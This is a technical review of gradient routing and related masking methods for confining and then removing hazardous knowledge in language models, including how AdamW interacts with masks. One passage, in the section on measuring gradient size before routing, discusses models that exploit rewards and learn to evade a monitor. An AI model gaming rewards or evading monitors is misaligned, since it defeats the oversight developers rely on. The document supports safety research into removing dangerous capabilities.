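The masked model has the highest penalty on biology, as intended, although the exact figure is less certain than the ranking. Training tokens grew in proportion to model size, so the smallest model in the fit, with 34 million parameters, used about 1.8% of the largest one's computation. The masked model's equivalent of 1% is therefore just outside the fitted range, while the filters' 4% and 5% are inside it.

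The result on adjacent fields is harder to judge. Neither the weak filter nor the masks let the kept parameters learn from labelled biology articles, yet the penalty is 7% with the filter and 38% with the masks, so something besides the loss of those articles must account for the difference. One explanation is that the removable parameters also learned medicine and chemistry from unlabelled articles, and ablation then deleted that knowledge. Shilov and colleagues present the result as a middle way, since the masked model retains more knowledge of adjacent fields than the strictly filtered model and less knowledge of biology than either filtered model.

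On general text, the filtered models do better than an ordinarily trained model because they train on other subjects during the steps that would have gone to biology. In the masked model, those steps instead train weights that will be removed.

To rule out general damage, Shilov and colleagues compared whole training runs as well as final models. The masked model had a higher biology loss than either filtered model at any given loss on general text or on adjacent fields. The increase was spread over many biology tokens, so a few extreme failures do not explain it. The same pattern appeared when they used "Military and warfare" as the forget category.

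They then fine-tuned all the parameters on an equal mixture of forget and retain data and counted the steps each model took to reach the biology loss of an ordinary model. Each step contained 260,000 forget tokens. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU took 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325, and the strictly filtered and masked models each took 350.

The advantage over RMU is large, and no plausible correction would remove it. The advantage over weak filtering is only 25 steps, which may be just one measuring interval, since all the reported counts are multiples of 25. The two methods are also roughly equal in the control that matches the models on general knowledge. For that control, Shilov and colleagues started the weakly filtered model from step 8,500 and the strictly filtered one from step 8,000, out of about 9,700. Parity is still a good result for a hard mask, because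 it means that, by this test, the kept parameters hold no more recoverable biology than those of a model that never saw the labelled articles.

A model of this size can't answer test questions about hazardous biology well enough for the scores to be informative, so the only evidence is losses. Others have since used gradient routing on much larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters in the fine-tuning experiments of *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

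### Uncovering one matrix at a time

Shilov and colleagues also trained variants on the same Wikipedia task to test whether the gaps in the derivation matter in practice. The variants have the same removable heads and units but differ in coverage.

| Variant | Kept parameters that forget data still update | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full Selective Gradient Masking | Normalization layers | Better trade-off than either filter |
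| Joint projection | Also W₂, W_O and their biases | Lower retain loss, but worse trade-off than either filter |
| Joint attention | Also all other attention weights | Lower retain loss, but worse trade-off than either filter |
| Activation-gradient masks, as in Cloud and colleagues | Projections, and everything in unmasked layers | Trade-off like the weak filter's, at far greater training cost |
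| Kept units set to zero in the forward pass | Biases after the projections, by the derivation above | Trade-off like the weak filter's, at greater training cost |

The first two rows differ only in the projections, so they give the cleanest comparison. When forget data can update W₂ and W_O, the kept part learns more from biology articles, and its loss on general text and adjacent fields falls. But it also learns enough biology to make the trade-off worse than simply filtering out the articles. So the effect in the small example, where the kept weight in W₂ moved from 2 to 2.2, also occurs in real training.

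The activation-gradient masks have the other drawback. At the end of training, the model's losses on both retain and forget data roughly matched those of the weakly filtered model after 20% of its training. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to the blocked backward paths, the effect that reduced the gradient of x from −6 to −2. This is plausible, but the variant also leaves whole layers unmasked, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

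The activation-gradient variant leaves more matrices uncovered than the joint-projection variant, yet it has the better trade-off when models are compared at equal retain loss, so the number of uncovered matrices does not predict the trade-off by itself. The activation-gradient variant achieves this by learning everything slowly, which would make it a poor choice for a large training run.

The derivation contradicts the published description of the last variant. Shilov and colleagues write that setting the kept units to zero does not block updates to the projections. But in the block above, the gradient of W₂ is δhᵀ, so a unit with zero activation contributes nothing to it, and only a bias added to y would still be updated. If their program sets the units to zero after f, the kept units' projection weights are protected from updates, and the variant's weakness must come from the changed loss.

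They also tried looser partitions meant to make the model better at biology before ablation, which is useful if trusted users will get the unablated model.

### When the kept part needs the removable part

Even when gradient masks cover every parameter, they cannot stop the retained parameters from adapting to the ones that will be removed. In the introduction's toy line, the intercept adapted to the slope in this way, although no forget example ever updated the intercept. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, observed the same problem in a language model. They wanted to remove verbatim memory of 100 children's stories that appeared 128 times each, among 20,000 that appeared once. They used gradient masks so that the repeated stories updated one set of MLP neurons and all other stories updated another.

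Even before ablation, the model's loss on new stories was clearly worse than with ordinary training, because the general neurons could learn nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memory neurons did further damage, which grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues trace the added damage to the forward pass, where the memory neurons were active on every story, so the general neurons learned to produce the right answer in combination with them. For a simplified linear network, they prove that the ablated model stays a definite distance from one that never saw the memorized example.

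Selective Gradient Masking addresses the second failure by setting the removable parameters to zero on labelled retain data. In the Wikipedia run, however, only a tenth of the non-biology articles were labelled. On the rest, the removable parameters were active, and the kept parameters could come to depend on them. The first failure remains because no hard mask can prevent it.

Ghosal and colleagues' own solution doesn't use a gradient mask. The shared neurons are active on every text and learn from all of it. Each story also activates a small, fixed subset of a separate pool of neurons, the memorization sinks. Training on other stories overwrites what the shared neurons have stored about a particular story but seldom changes its sinks. The sinks therefore memorize the story first, leaving little error for the shared neurons to learn from.

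With all sinks removed, such a model generally performed about as well as one trained in the ordinary way, but forgetting was less complete. The loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorized them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between memorized and new stories. The shared neurons had thus retained a good part of the undesired signal because they were allowed to learn from everything.

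Shilov and colleagues liken their joint-attention variant to this method, but the variant is closer to the gradient masking that Ghosal and colleagues tried first and rejected, because it still keeps forget data from updating the general neurons in W₁.

### Fixing the partition before or after training

All these methods need the developer to decide in advance which weights will be removable. The evidence so far is mostly against the more convenient alternative, which is to train normally, find out afterwards where the unwanted knowledge sits, and delete it there.

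Undesired knowledge may not be stored in a separate set of parameters. Ghosal and colleagues trained ordinary models on repeated text and then used two standard methods to look for the neurons responsible for storing it. When the repeated text was a string of random tokens, one of the methods removed it with little harm to the model. When it was a natural story, removal was less complete and did more damage. Their analysis of a small linear model suggests that this happens because gradient descent tends to store a natural sentence in features the model already uses for language in general. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) also supports the view that storage is shared. With the data and the unlearning algorithms held fixed, models whose internal features overlapped less lost less of their useful knowledge.

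Current unlearning methods have trouble finding the weights that store particular information, even when training has confined it to a separate set of weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained existing models of one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from a published synthetic data set. They divided the people into six groups and used gradient masks so that each group's data could update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the maskable weights. They therefore knew which weights stored each group's details. Three groups then served as forget data and three as retain data. Existing unlearning methods made the models stop giving out the details to be forgotten, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks recovered the details. When the researchers restricted a simple unlearning method to the correct weights, it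 erased the details well and resisted the same attacks.

This experiment shows how much it helps to know the location in advance. It is weaker evidence of how badly the search would go in an ordinary model, because weights scattered at random are probably harder to identify than any natural arrangement. Imperfect search may also limit pruning, which deletes the neurons that seem most important for an ability. Pruned models often relearn the ability quickly, and Cloud and colleagues suggest this may be because the search found only part of the network responsible for it.

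A location can also become outdated during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, and tracked the circuits for several tasks, meaning the components and connections that matter most for each task. The circuits moved during training, even for tasks the model had already mastered. Attention components moved much more than MLP components.

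Chen and colleagues then compared three ways of fine-tuning: updating everything, updating only the 800 components in the initial circuit, and updating 800 components chosen at random. On arithmetic, both restricted versions beat full fine-tuning, but the circuit's components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. They think this is because the initial circuit omits components that the task will need later, and freezing those hinders learning. In support of this, a circuit taken from the end of an unrestricted run gave a clear advantage when they used it from the start.

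Hazardous knowledge may be a milder case, since factual knowledge seems to be stored mostly in the MLPs. When Chen and colleagues made a model unlearn questions on dangerous biology, using the identified components worked slightly better than using random ones. The model got 73.6% of the biology questions wrong, compared with 71.6% for random components, and its accuracy on an unrelated test was 45.7%, compared with 44.1%. For completing repeated patterns, a skill that depends on attention, the differences were 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points. Locating components in advance therefore helps somewhat with facts, but testing only on facts would make the approach look more reliable than it is.

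A partition fixed before training doesn't require developers to predict where knowledge will go, because the masks restrict where the model can learn from labelled forget data at every step. On present evidence, that makes it the safer choice, as long as the masks stay on. If a developer fine-tunes the complete model without masks before ablating, the fine-tuning could move knowledge into the kept parameters, as it moved circuits in Chen and colleagues' study. Ablating before any unmasked training avoids this particular risk. Chen and colleagues studied models without a partition, so how fast knowledge would move in a partitioned model is unknown.

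The main disadvantage of deciding early what to remove is that nothing else can be removed later. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) reduces this problem by giving every source its own sink neurons before training starts. In a model with a billion parameters, each of about six million Wikipedia articles activates 100 sink neurons from a pool of 8,000, alongside 500 shared neurons in each layer. Switching off one article's sink neurons removed facts found only in that article and left facts that other articles also contain, much as retraining without the article would. Ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. In a second experiment, which removed the Harry Potter books, fewer than ten steps of training reversed the ordinary unlearning, while the model with sinks resisted the same attack.

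Ghosal and colleagues criticize gradient routing for preventing the model from learning jointly across sources. Selective Gradient Masking prevents this in only one direction. The forward pass on a biology article uses all the weights, so the removable part can build on general knowledge from the kept part, but the kept part can't learn anything general from text labelled as biology.

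## How the optimizer can undo a mask or a scaling factor

The masks in the previous section act on gradients, and the worked examples then subtracted η times the gradient from each parameter. Language models rarely train that way. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues both use AdamW, a standard optimizer that processes each gradient further before it changes a weight. For every parameter w, AdamW keeps a running mean m of the gradient g and a running mean v of its square:

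m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The update divides m by the root of v and includes weight decay, a small pull towards zero:

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε) − ηλw

Both teams set β₁ to 0.9, β₂ to 0.95 and the weight decay strength λ to 0.1. The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. AdamW also corrects m and v for starting at zero, which matters only in the first steps. The older Adam uses the same averages but has no separate decay term, so a developer who wants weight decay adds λw to the gradient.

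### Factors that cancel and proportions that survive

If a mask multiplies every gradient that a parameter receives by 0.1, Adam's m and √v both fall to a tenth, and their ratio stays the same. The parameter therefore moves by η per step whether its steady gradient is 0.5 or 0.05. Under plain gradient descent, it would move a tenth as far with the smaller gradient. In the toy line from the introduction, a mask weight of 0.25 made gradient descent move the intercept from 1 to 0.95 instead of 0.8. Adam's first step moves it to 0.9 with or without that mask weight, and only a mask weight of 0 leaves it at 1.

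The result differs if the mask scales only the forget gradients. For example, a kept parameter might receive a gradient of 1 from retain data and 1 from forget data in every batch.

| Mask | Total gradient | Step | Part due to retain data | Part due to forget data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | η | 0.50η | 0.50η |
| Both gradients × 0.1 | 0.2 | η | 0.50η | 0.50η |
| Forget gradient × 0.1 | 1.1 | η | 0.91η | 0.09η |
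| Forget gradient × 0 | 1 | η | η | 0 |

In the third row, the forget data have a tenth of the influence of the retain data, as the developer intended. But Adam restores the step to its full length, so the forget data's part of the step falls only about 5.5-fold, from 0.50η to 0.09η. When forget batches are rare, they hardly affect v, so the reduction is almost exactly tenfold.

The order of the data also matters, because with β₂ = 0.95 the average v mostly reflects roughly the last 20 steps. If 60 forget batches arrive in a row, each with its gradient scaled from 1 to 0.1, v shrinks, and by the last one the parameter moves about 0.4η per step instead of 0.1η. A soft mask therefore works better when the forget data are spread through training than when they are in one block.

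Adam also gives different results for two soft methods that are equivalent under plain gradient descent: multiplying the gradient by a fraction and updating with that probability. For a parameter that receives only forget gradients, multiplying them by 0.25 has no lasting effect, and the parameter moves by η per batch. Suppose the program instead passes the gradient to the optimizer a quarter of the time and passes zeros otherwise. Then m averages a quarter of the gradient, but √v is about half of it, so the parameter moves by about 0.5η per batch. The average falls to 0.25η only if the program skips the optimizer altogether on the other batches.

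### A zeroed gradient does not freeze a weight

Shilov and colleagues set the gradients of the kept parameters to zero on labelled forget data before the optimizer step. If AdamW then runs as usual on those parameters, they still move, because the average m shrinks by only 10% per step and √v by about 2.5%. A parameter that has been moving by η per step therefore moves about 12η further after its gradients become zero.

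This coasting carries no undesired signal if every gradient in m came from retain data. The parameter is then finishing an update that retain data began, even while the model processes a virology paper. The coasting carries undesired signal if forget gradients entered m earlier. This can happen because nobody labelled the examples, because a soft rule let part of the gradient through, or because the developer switched the masks on partway through training. In the last case, clearing m and v when the masks start removes what is left of those gradients. Otherwise, their contribution to m takes 44 steps to fall below 1% of its initial size.

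When the gradient from a forget batch reaches a kept parameter, only a tenth of it enters m immediately, and most of the resulting movement comes during later batches. Measuring how far the kept parameters move on forget batches is therefore a poor test of update leakage, because it misses most of the movement that forget gradients cause and counts harmless movement carried over from earlier batches.

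Weight decay depends only on the parameter's current value, so it carries no information from the forget data, but it can still erase useful knowledge. At the peak learning rate in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia run, 0.006, each step removes 0.06% of a weight, so 1,000 steps without a gradient would remove about 45%. Labelled biology was only 3.7% of that data, so the kept parameters would never have gone that long without a retain gradient. Removable parameters are at greater risk because many steps may pass between forget batches. Decay during those steps weakens the ability the developer wanted to store there, which matters if trusted users will get the model before ablation.

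The older Adam shrinks masked weights much faster than AdamW because it adds the decay term λw to the gradient. If the program zeroes the data gradient, λw is the only gradient left. Once v has adjusted, Adam divides λw by its own size, so the weight moves towards zero by η per step, whatever the value of λ. At a learning rate of 0.006, a weight of 0.05 would reach zero in about eight steps. AdamW would shrink the same weight by 0.00003 in the first step.

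### Forget data can change the size of retain updates

Even when no forget gradient reaches a kept parameter, the forget data can change how far the parameter moves on retain data. For example, if half of all batches are forget batches and the optimizer processes zero gradients for the kept parameters on those batches, v falls to half its usual value. Each retain batch then moves those parameters about 41% further than it would if the program skipped the optimizer on forget batches. If only 3.7% of batches are forget batches, the increase is only about 2%.

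Unmasked forget gradients have the opposite effect. Suppose a parameter usually receives gradients of about 1, and one forget batch produces a gradient of 10. The root of v rises from 1 to about 2.4, so the next retain gradients have less than half their usual effect, and this reduction takes about 50 steps to fade. This can happen in embeddings that learn from all data, or when the classifier misses forget examples. A mask weight of 0.1 would reduce the forget gradient to 1 and leave v unchanged.

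Clipping links parameters that are otherwise independent. To prevent very large updates, many training programs scale down the whole gradient vector if its length, or norm, exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1, and in one batch the retain data give the kept parameters a gradient of norm 0.8 while the forget data give the removable parameters a gradient of norm 3. The total norm is √(0.8² + 3²), or about 3.1, so clipping multiplies everything by 0.32. The kept parameters then receive a gradient of norm 0.26 instead of the 0.8 they would have received without the forget data. AdamW would cancel this factor if it were the same at every step, but here it applies only to batches that contain forget data, so the retain examples in those batches count for less.

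The remedy is to measure and clip each set of parameters separately, after masking. If the program clips before it masks, the norm also includes forget gradients that the mask will then remove. Roland and colleagues clip at a norm of 1.0 but do not specify whether they measure the norm over the whole network or over each set.

These changes in size carry no information about which way the forget data would have pushed a kept parameter. They therefore leak much less than an unmasked gradient would, and are a bigger concern for stability than for leakage.

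These effects follow from the update rule, but neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues measured them separately. The closest measurement comes from unlearning after training. In *DualOptim*, Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) made an image classifier forget a random tenth of its training photographs. They alternated between updates that worsen its performance on those photographs and updates that preserve its performance on the rest. The gradients for forgetting varied widely and were much larger than the gradients for retaining. With one plain optimizer for both, results differed greatly between five random choices of photographs to forget, even after careful tuning.

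Sharing an optimizer between forget and retain updates is a problem partly because momentum carries forget gradients into retain steps. In the version that Zhong and colleagues analyse, each step uses the new gradient plus a fixed fraction of the previous momentum. If that fraction is 0.9 and a first forget gradient of 10 is followed by a retain gradient of 1, the retain step is 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, and nine tenths of it come from the forget data. Switching to Adam made the results steadier but left a clear gap to a model retrained without the photographs. Keeping separate momentum for the two kinds of data, with Adam for the forget updates, also narrowed the gap. Zhong and colleagues also prove that, if forget and retain gradients are nearly uncorrelated, the worst-case variance of the weights is no higher with separate momentum than with shared momentum.

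Unlike in gradient routing, both kinds of update in their setting act on the same weights, and the forget updates are meant to remove knowledge. The experiment shows that shared optimizer state can make training unstable, but it does not show how much this matters when masks already divide the parameters. Their remedy would also cancel the effect of a fractional mask, because an Adam optimizer that receives only forget gradients cancels any constant factor on them. The developer would have to set the strength of the forget updates through that optimizer's learning rate.

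### A separate optimizer for each set of parameters

Roland and colleagues use a separate AdamW optimizer for the shared parameters and for each removable module. After each batch, they run only the optimizers of the parts that received a gradient. They credit the use of separate optimizers to Shilov and colleagues, whose paper describes only zeroing gradients.

Splitting the optimizer helps because the program can skip one optimizer's step while another runs. The skipped optimizer applies no momentum or weight decay and leaves its averages unchanged, so the parameters it controls stay frozen. The split alone has no effect, since AdamW already keeps a separate m and v for every parameter.

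This matters most for a module that learns from rare data. If one batch in 400 is virology and the module's optimizer keeps stepping on zero gradients in between, m and v shrink to almost nothing before the next virology batch. That batch then moves a parameter by about 0.45η immediately and by 5.8η in total, as the parameter keeps moving during the zero-gradient steps that follow. Each batch's noise goes into the weights without being averaged with that of earlier virology batches. If the optimizer steps only on virology batches, m averages over roughly the last ten of them, which cancels much of the noise.

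Separate optimizers don't help with parameters that learn from both kinds of data. In Roland and colleagues' models, some virology batches also update the shared parameters, and those gradients enter the same m and v as the gradients from general text.

Gradients also have to be correct before they reach the optimizer. To save memory, Roland and colleagues split each large batch into micro-batches and add up the gradients before a single update. If the micro-batches have different masks, a simple implementation adds gradients from general text to a virology module's total and can't remove them later. Roland and colleagues therefore detach a module's parameters during every micro-batch that should not train it, which leaves the forward pass unchanged.

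A test compared this mixed arrangement with one in which all micro-batches in an update have the same label and mask. It used models with 200 million parameters and one run per setting. The table gives compute ratios relative to the ordinary model trained on mixed updates.

| Model | Micro-batches in each update | General text | Retained specialist topics | Forget topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One kind | 0.95 | 0.76 | – |
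| Ordinary | Mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Modular | One kind | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Modular | Mixed | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |

Mixing greatly improved the modular model on the specialist topics it was meant to keep and barely changed its performance on forget topics. Roland and colleagues attribute the modular model's poor result without mixing to general-text gradients that dilute the modules' own. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary model has no modules and also drops to 0.76. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, spreading out the virology passages instead of grouping them would make little difference. Clipping and the division by √v both weaken a large gradient that arrives all at once, so they are likely causes, but the experiment does not isolate them.

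### Measuring gradient size before routing

Training cannot skip an optimizer when a single update combines examples with different masks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* handles this case by changing the optimizer's formula. The method adds two equal sets of neurons to a trained model, one kept and one removable, and a monitor flags attempts that exploit the reward. On flagged attempts, the method multiplies the kept set's gradient by 0 and the removable set's by 2. The doubling makes up for the missing update to the kept set, so that training reinforces flagged behaviour as strongly overall as it would without routing. Otherwise, the monitor would in effect lower the reward for behaviour it can detect, and the model could learn to exploit the reward in ways the monitor misses.

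AdamW would cancel much of this correction, since it divides each set's gradient by that gradient's usual size. The modified rule therefore computes the two averages from different gradients:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ḡ²

Here g is the routed gradient, with the factors 0 and 2, and ḡ is the unrouted gradient, with both factors set to 1. The rest of AdamW stays the same.

Suppose that in every batch, the flagged attempts together contribute a gradient of 1 to each parameter in both sets, and so do the unflagged attempts. Without routing, each parameter's gradient is 2. With routing, it is 1 in the kept set and 1 + 2 = 3 in the removable set.

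| Rule | Step in kept set | Step in removable set | Total due to unflagged attempts | Total due to flagged attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No routing | η | η | η | η |
| Routing, ordinary AdamW | η | η | 1.33η | 0.67η |
| Routing, modified rule | 0.5η | 1.5η | η | η |

With ordinary AdamW, flagged behaviour would get half as much reinforcement as unflagged behaviour. The modified rule restores the balance.

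The average ḡ for each set covers only the attempts on which that set was active. In the smaller experiments, each batch has 512 attempts with both sets active and 128 with the removable set switched off. If the monitor flags nothing, the removable set's steps are 512/640, or 0.8, of the usual size, which matches the share of attempts on which it was active. Ordinary AdamW would restore these steps to full size.

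A drawback of the modified rule is that flagged attempts now affect v in the kept set, so they influence the size of its steps, though not the direction of m. The rule also loses a safeguard of ordinary Adam, which keeps most steps close to η or below because the same gradients enter m and v. For example, if unflagged attempts contribute 1 and flagged attempts contribute −0.9, the unrouted gradient is only 0.1, and the kept parameter moves by 10η. Differences between batches would normally keep v well above that level, but the risk is greatest where flagged and unflagged attempts pull in opposite directions. The paper reports no comparison with ordinary AdamW, so both the benefit and the risk are derived only from algebra.

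## Graded masks and part-time sharing of parameters

Much of what researchers call gradient routing is deliberately partly soft, so that the kept part of the network can still learn ordinary language from the forget data. Developers may vary the mask's strength from word to word, or let the forget data update the kept parameters only some of the time.

### Mask weights set by word counts

Cloud and colleagues call their method for language models Expand, Route, Ablate. They applied it to a 28-million-parameter transformer and a set of children's stories. The forget data were the one-fifth of the stories that mention a tree, a forest or a woodland. They first added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five of the transformer's eight layers. They then trained the network from scratch with masked gradients in those layers, deleted the added neurons, and repaired the damage from the deletion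 with a few steps of training on 64 retain stories.

Most words in a story about a tree have nothing to do with trees. Cloud and colleagues therefore give each token a number c between 0 and 1, based on how often it occurs in forget stories compared with retain stories. In labelled forget stories, the mask weight on the original neurons is

mask weight = c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−0.75).

The added neurons always learn at full strength. The table shows the counts per 10,000 tokens and the mask weights that follow from the formula.

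| Token | Forget stories | Retain stories | c | Mask weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.000 | −0.75 |
| bird | 73.1 | 18.7 | 0.585 | 0.27 |
| walked | 9.7 | 4.5 | 0.909 | 0.84 |
| mom | 23.4 | 38.2 | 0.993 | 0.99 |

The word "tree" gets the full reversed weight of −0.75, while training on "bird" still affects the original neurons at about a quarter of the usual strength. Cloud and colleagues list c rather than these weights under the heading "mask weight", so a reader could take the 0.000 listed for "tree" to mean a plain block. Adam does not cancel the weights, because the same neurons also learn from the rest of the text.

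A negative weight trains the original neurons to do the opposite of what the example teaches. Where the next word is "tree", updates to the original neurons make it less likely, while updates to the added neurons make it more likely. In the small block from the discussion of stop-gradients, the kept unit contributes 2 to the output, the removable unit contributes 1, and the forget target is 5. A mask weight of −0.75 changes the kept unit's activation gradient from −4 to 3. One update at a learning rate of 0.1 then lowers the kept unit's contribution to 1.54 and raises the removable unit's to 1.44, so the output moves from 3 to 2.98, slightly further from the target. After a second update, the contributions are 0.86 and 2.08, and the output is 2.94.

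Cloud and colleagues suspect that this kind of "internal tug of war" occurs in their models. If so, a rise in forget loss after ablation would be ambiguous evidence of forgetting. With the added neurons removed, nothing would counter the original neurons' push against "tree", so the loss would rise even if the added neurons had never taken over any knowledge. The kept parameters would still have learned from the forget data, but in the opposite direction.

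As a preliminary check, they compared the ablated models with one that had never seen the forget stories. The ablated models had a higher average loss on the unrouted words of forget stories, but a lower one on the routed words. Suppression alone should have made the routed words the hardest to predict, so it can't be the whole explanation. The check is weak, though, because the comparison model had never seen the word "tree", and general damage could account for the ablated models' higher loss on the unrouted words. In one published sample that looks like suppression, the ablated model wrote that the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", with a word such as "tree" missing after "big".

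Cloud and colleagues gave all 20 routed tokens in their larger virology model a weight of −0.00000005, which amounts to a hard block in the masked layers rather than a graded mask.

### A core that learns some of the time

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published a method that softens the partition by chance instead of by fractions. They call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each block of the transformer keeps its usual MLP, the core, and gains a small extra MLP for each forget topic. The output of the layer is

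core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + … + mₙ × moduleₙ(h),

where h is the input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The label on the data decides which modules are on, so the network has no gate to learn. Two probabilities control the sharing.

| Batch | Active in the forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forget topic i | Core and module i | Module i always; the shared parameters with probability p_as |
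| General text, usually | Core alone | Shared parameters |
| General text, with probability p_cr | Core and one random module | Shared parameters and that module |

The shared parameters include the core, the attention layers, the embeddings and the normalization layers, so when p_as is 0, labelled forget data cannot update any kept parameter and the separation is hard. The second probability, p_cr, lets general text into the removable modules, so the core learns to work both with and without them. After training, the developer switches on the modules each user is allowed to have.

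A constant mask weight of 0.3 on the shared parameters would pass the same average signal as the random rule with p_as = 0.3. Over 1,000 forget batches with similar gradients, the random rule would pass about 300, give or take 14 or 15, so the totals would differ by only about 5%. The difference is larger for a rare fact. If a hazardous detail occurs in only one batch, the random rule blocks it from the shared parameters 70% of the time and passes it at full strength 30% of the time, while a constant weight always passes it at 30% strength. If the detail occurs in ten batches, the random rule has a 97% chance of passing at least one of them, so it offers little protection against learning facts that many documents repeat.

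With AdamW, a constant weight would not slow learning in shared parameters that learn almost only from forget data, such as the input embedding of a rare virus's name. This gives the random rule a further advantage for those parameters. Roland and colleagues report no run with a constant weight, so this advantage is inferred only from AdamW's update rule.

### How leakage grows as the partition softens

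The clearest measurements come from Roland and colleagues' experiments on children's stories, in which four of the 48 topics had modules. They varied p_as with p_cr fixed at 0.5 and measured compute ratios. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary model trained on everything. "Retained topics" have their module on, and "forgotten topics" have it off. The last column shows relearning leakage, measured after fine-tuning on 128 passages from each forgotten topic.

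| Training | General stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_as = 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| p_as = 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| p_as = 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Output leakage and relearning leakage both grow roughly in proportion to p_as. The values at p_as = 0.3 lie slightly above a straight line between the two ends, but the difference is within the uncertainty of three runs. There is no sign of a low setting at which parameters can be shared without increasing leakage.

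The shared part is weaker overall when p_as is low, so a rough correction is to divide the ratio on forgotten topics by the ratio on general stories. The corrected ratio is 0.77 for p_as = 0, 0.82 for p_as = 0.3 and 0.92 for p_as = 1, compared with 0.81 for filtering. By this measure, the hard setting (p_as = 0) still has a small advantage over filtering, and p_as = 0.3 is about level with it.

In the row for p_as = 1, every forget example updates the whole shared network, as in ordinary training, yet switching off a topic's module still lowers the ratio from 1.04 to 0.89. So some separation arises without any gradient mask, because the module is always on for its own topic and seldom on for anything else. But this separation is shallow, since fine-tuning raises the ratio to 0.97, far above the 0.87 of filtered models.

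Branching is a useful comparison because it is a fully hard rule. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general stories only, froze it, and trained a LoRA adapter for each topic on a mixture of topic and general data. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. No forget gradient ever reaches the base model. The ratio on forgotten topics was 0.69 before fine-tuning and 0.77 after, almost the same as for modules with p_as = 0. The ratio was 0.84 on general stories and 0.93 on retained topics, partly because the adapters used some of the fixed training budget.

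Changing the mixture in the adapter phase traded performance on general stories against performance on retained topics. The ratio on forgotten topics stayed between 0.69 and 0.74, so this hard method offers no way to trade leakage against useful knowledge. Fine-tuning a complete copy of the base model for each topic did better on retained topics (1.03), but it requires storing and running a separate model for each topic.

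The other probability, p_cr, is the chance that general text also trains the removable parameters. With p_cr = 0, the modules never train on general stories and interfere with the core when they are on. The ratio on general stories is then 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on. The two ratios are equal near the middle of the p_cr range. Raising p_cr from 0 to 1 lowers the ratio on retained topics from 1.05 to 0.92, since the modules specialize less. It also lowers the ratio on forgotten topics from 0.77 to 0.71, and from 0.90 to 0.83 after fine-tuning. At p_cr = 1, some of this apparent forgetting must come from general damage to the core, which has never trained alone. Even so, nothing suggests that sharing in this direction adds leakage.

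Roland and colleagues also raised the number of topics with modules from four to 20, while keeping the forget topics' combined share of the training tokens at a fifth. General and retained performance stayed at about 0.9. The ratio on forgotten topics rose within a range of 0.65 to 0.74 before fine-tuning and 0.71 to 0.84 after it. They attribute the rise to each topic having less data.

### Hazardous topics and larger models

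Their more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four forget topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a private codebase. Each topic had about 40 million tokens. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so that a poor score on virology would reflect missing knowledge rather than an unfamiliar layout. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core.

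The partition in this experiment was less strict than it appears. Roland and colleagues set p_as to 0.5 and sampled the three scientific topics at three times their share of the data. Training therefore used each virology passage about three times, and the passage updated the shared parameters 1.5 times on average, compared with once in ordinary training. Even so, with the virology module off, the model was about as weak in virology as a model trained on filtered data.

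Random blocking can't explain that result by itself. The module learned on all three passes, which presumably left less error for the shared parameters to correct. These runs also grouped virology passages into whole batches, an arrangement that weakened learning on specialist topics even in the ordinary 200-million-parameter model discussed earlier. Any effect of this batching would be an implementation quirk rather than a benefit of modules.

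The modules and the LoRA adapters both came close to matching filtering on general text, retained topics and forgotten topics, before and after fine-tuning. With the virology module on, the model reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology, compared with 0.95 for LoRA. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five models compared, while the modules and LoRA each used the computation of one run. Fine-tuning again removed most of the effect of MaxEnt, the unlearning method.

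The relearning test used 512 passages from each forgotten topic, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes. Roland and colleagues say this represents a limited adversary and expect much more data to partly restore the knowledge, even in filtered models.

A module can also be partly on. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 after training. As that number increased, performance on the module's topic rose smoothly, while performance on general text stayed flat. Scaling the output this way does not affect leakage, because the weights no longer change.

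The modules did better than LoRA when several were on at once. With all four modules on, the model performed as well on virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained in that configuration. LoRA adapters generally interfered with one another. The reason for the difference is unclear, but it is unlikely to be the shape of the module. In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues used their own routing rule to train LoRA adapters and the branching procedure to train small MLPs, and the results depended on the training procedure, not the type of module.

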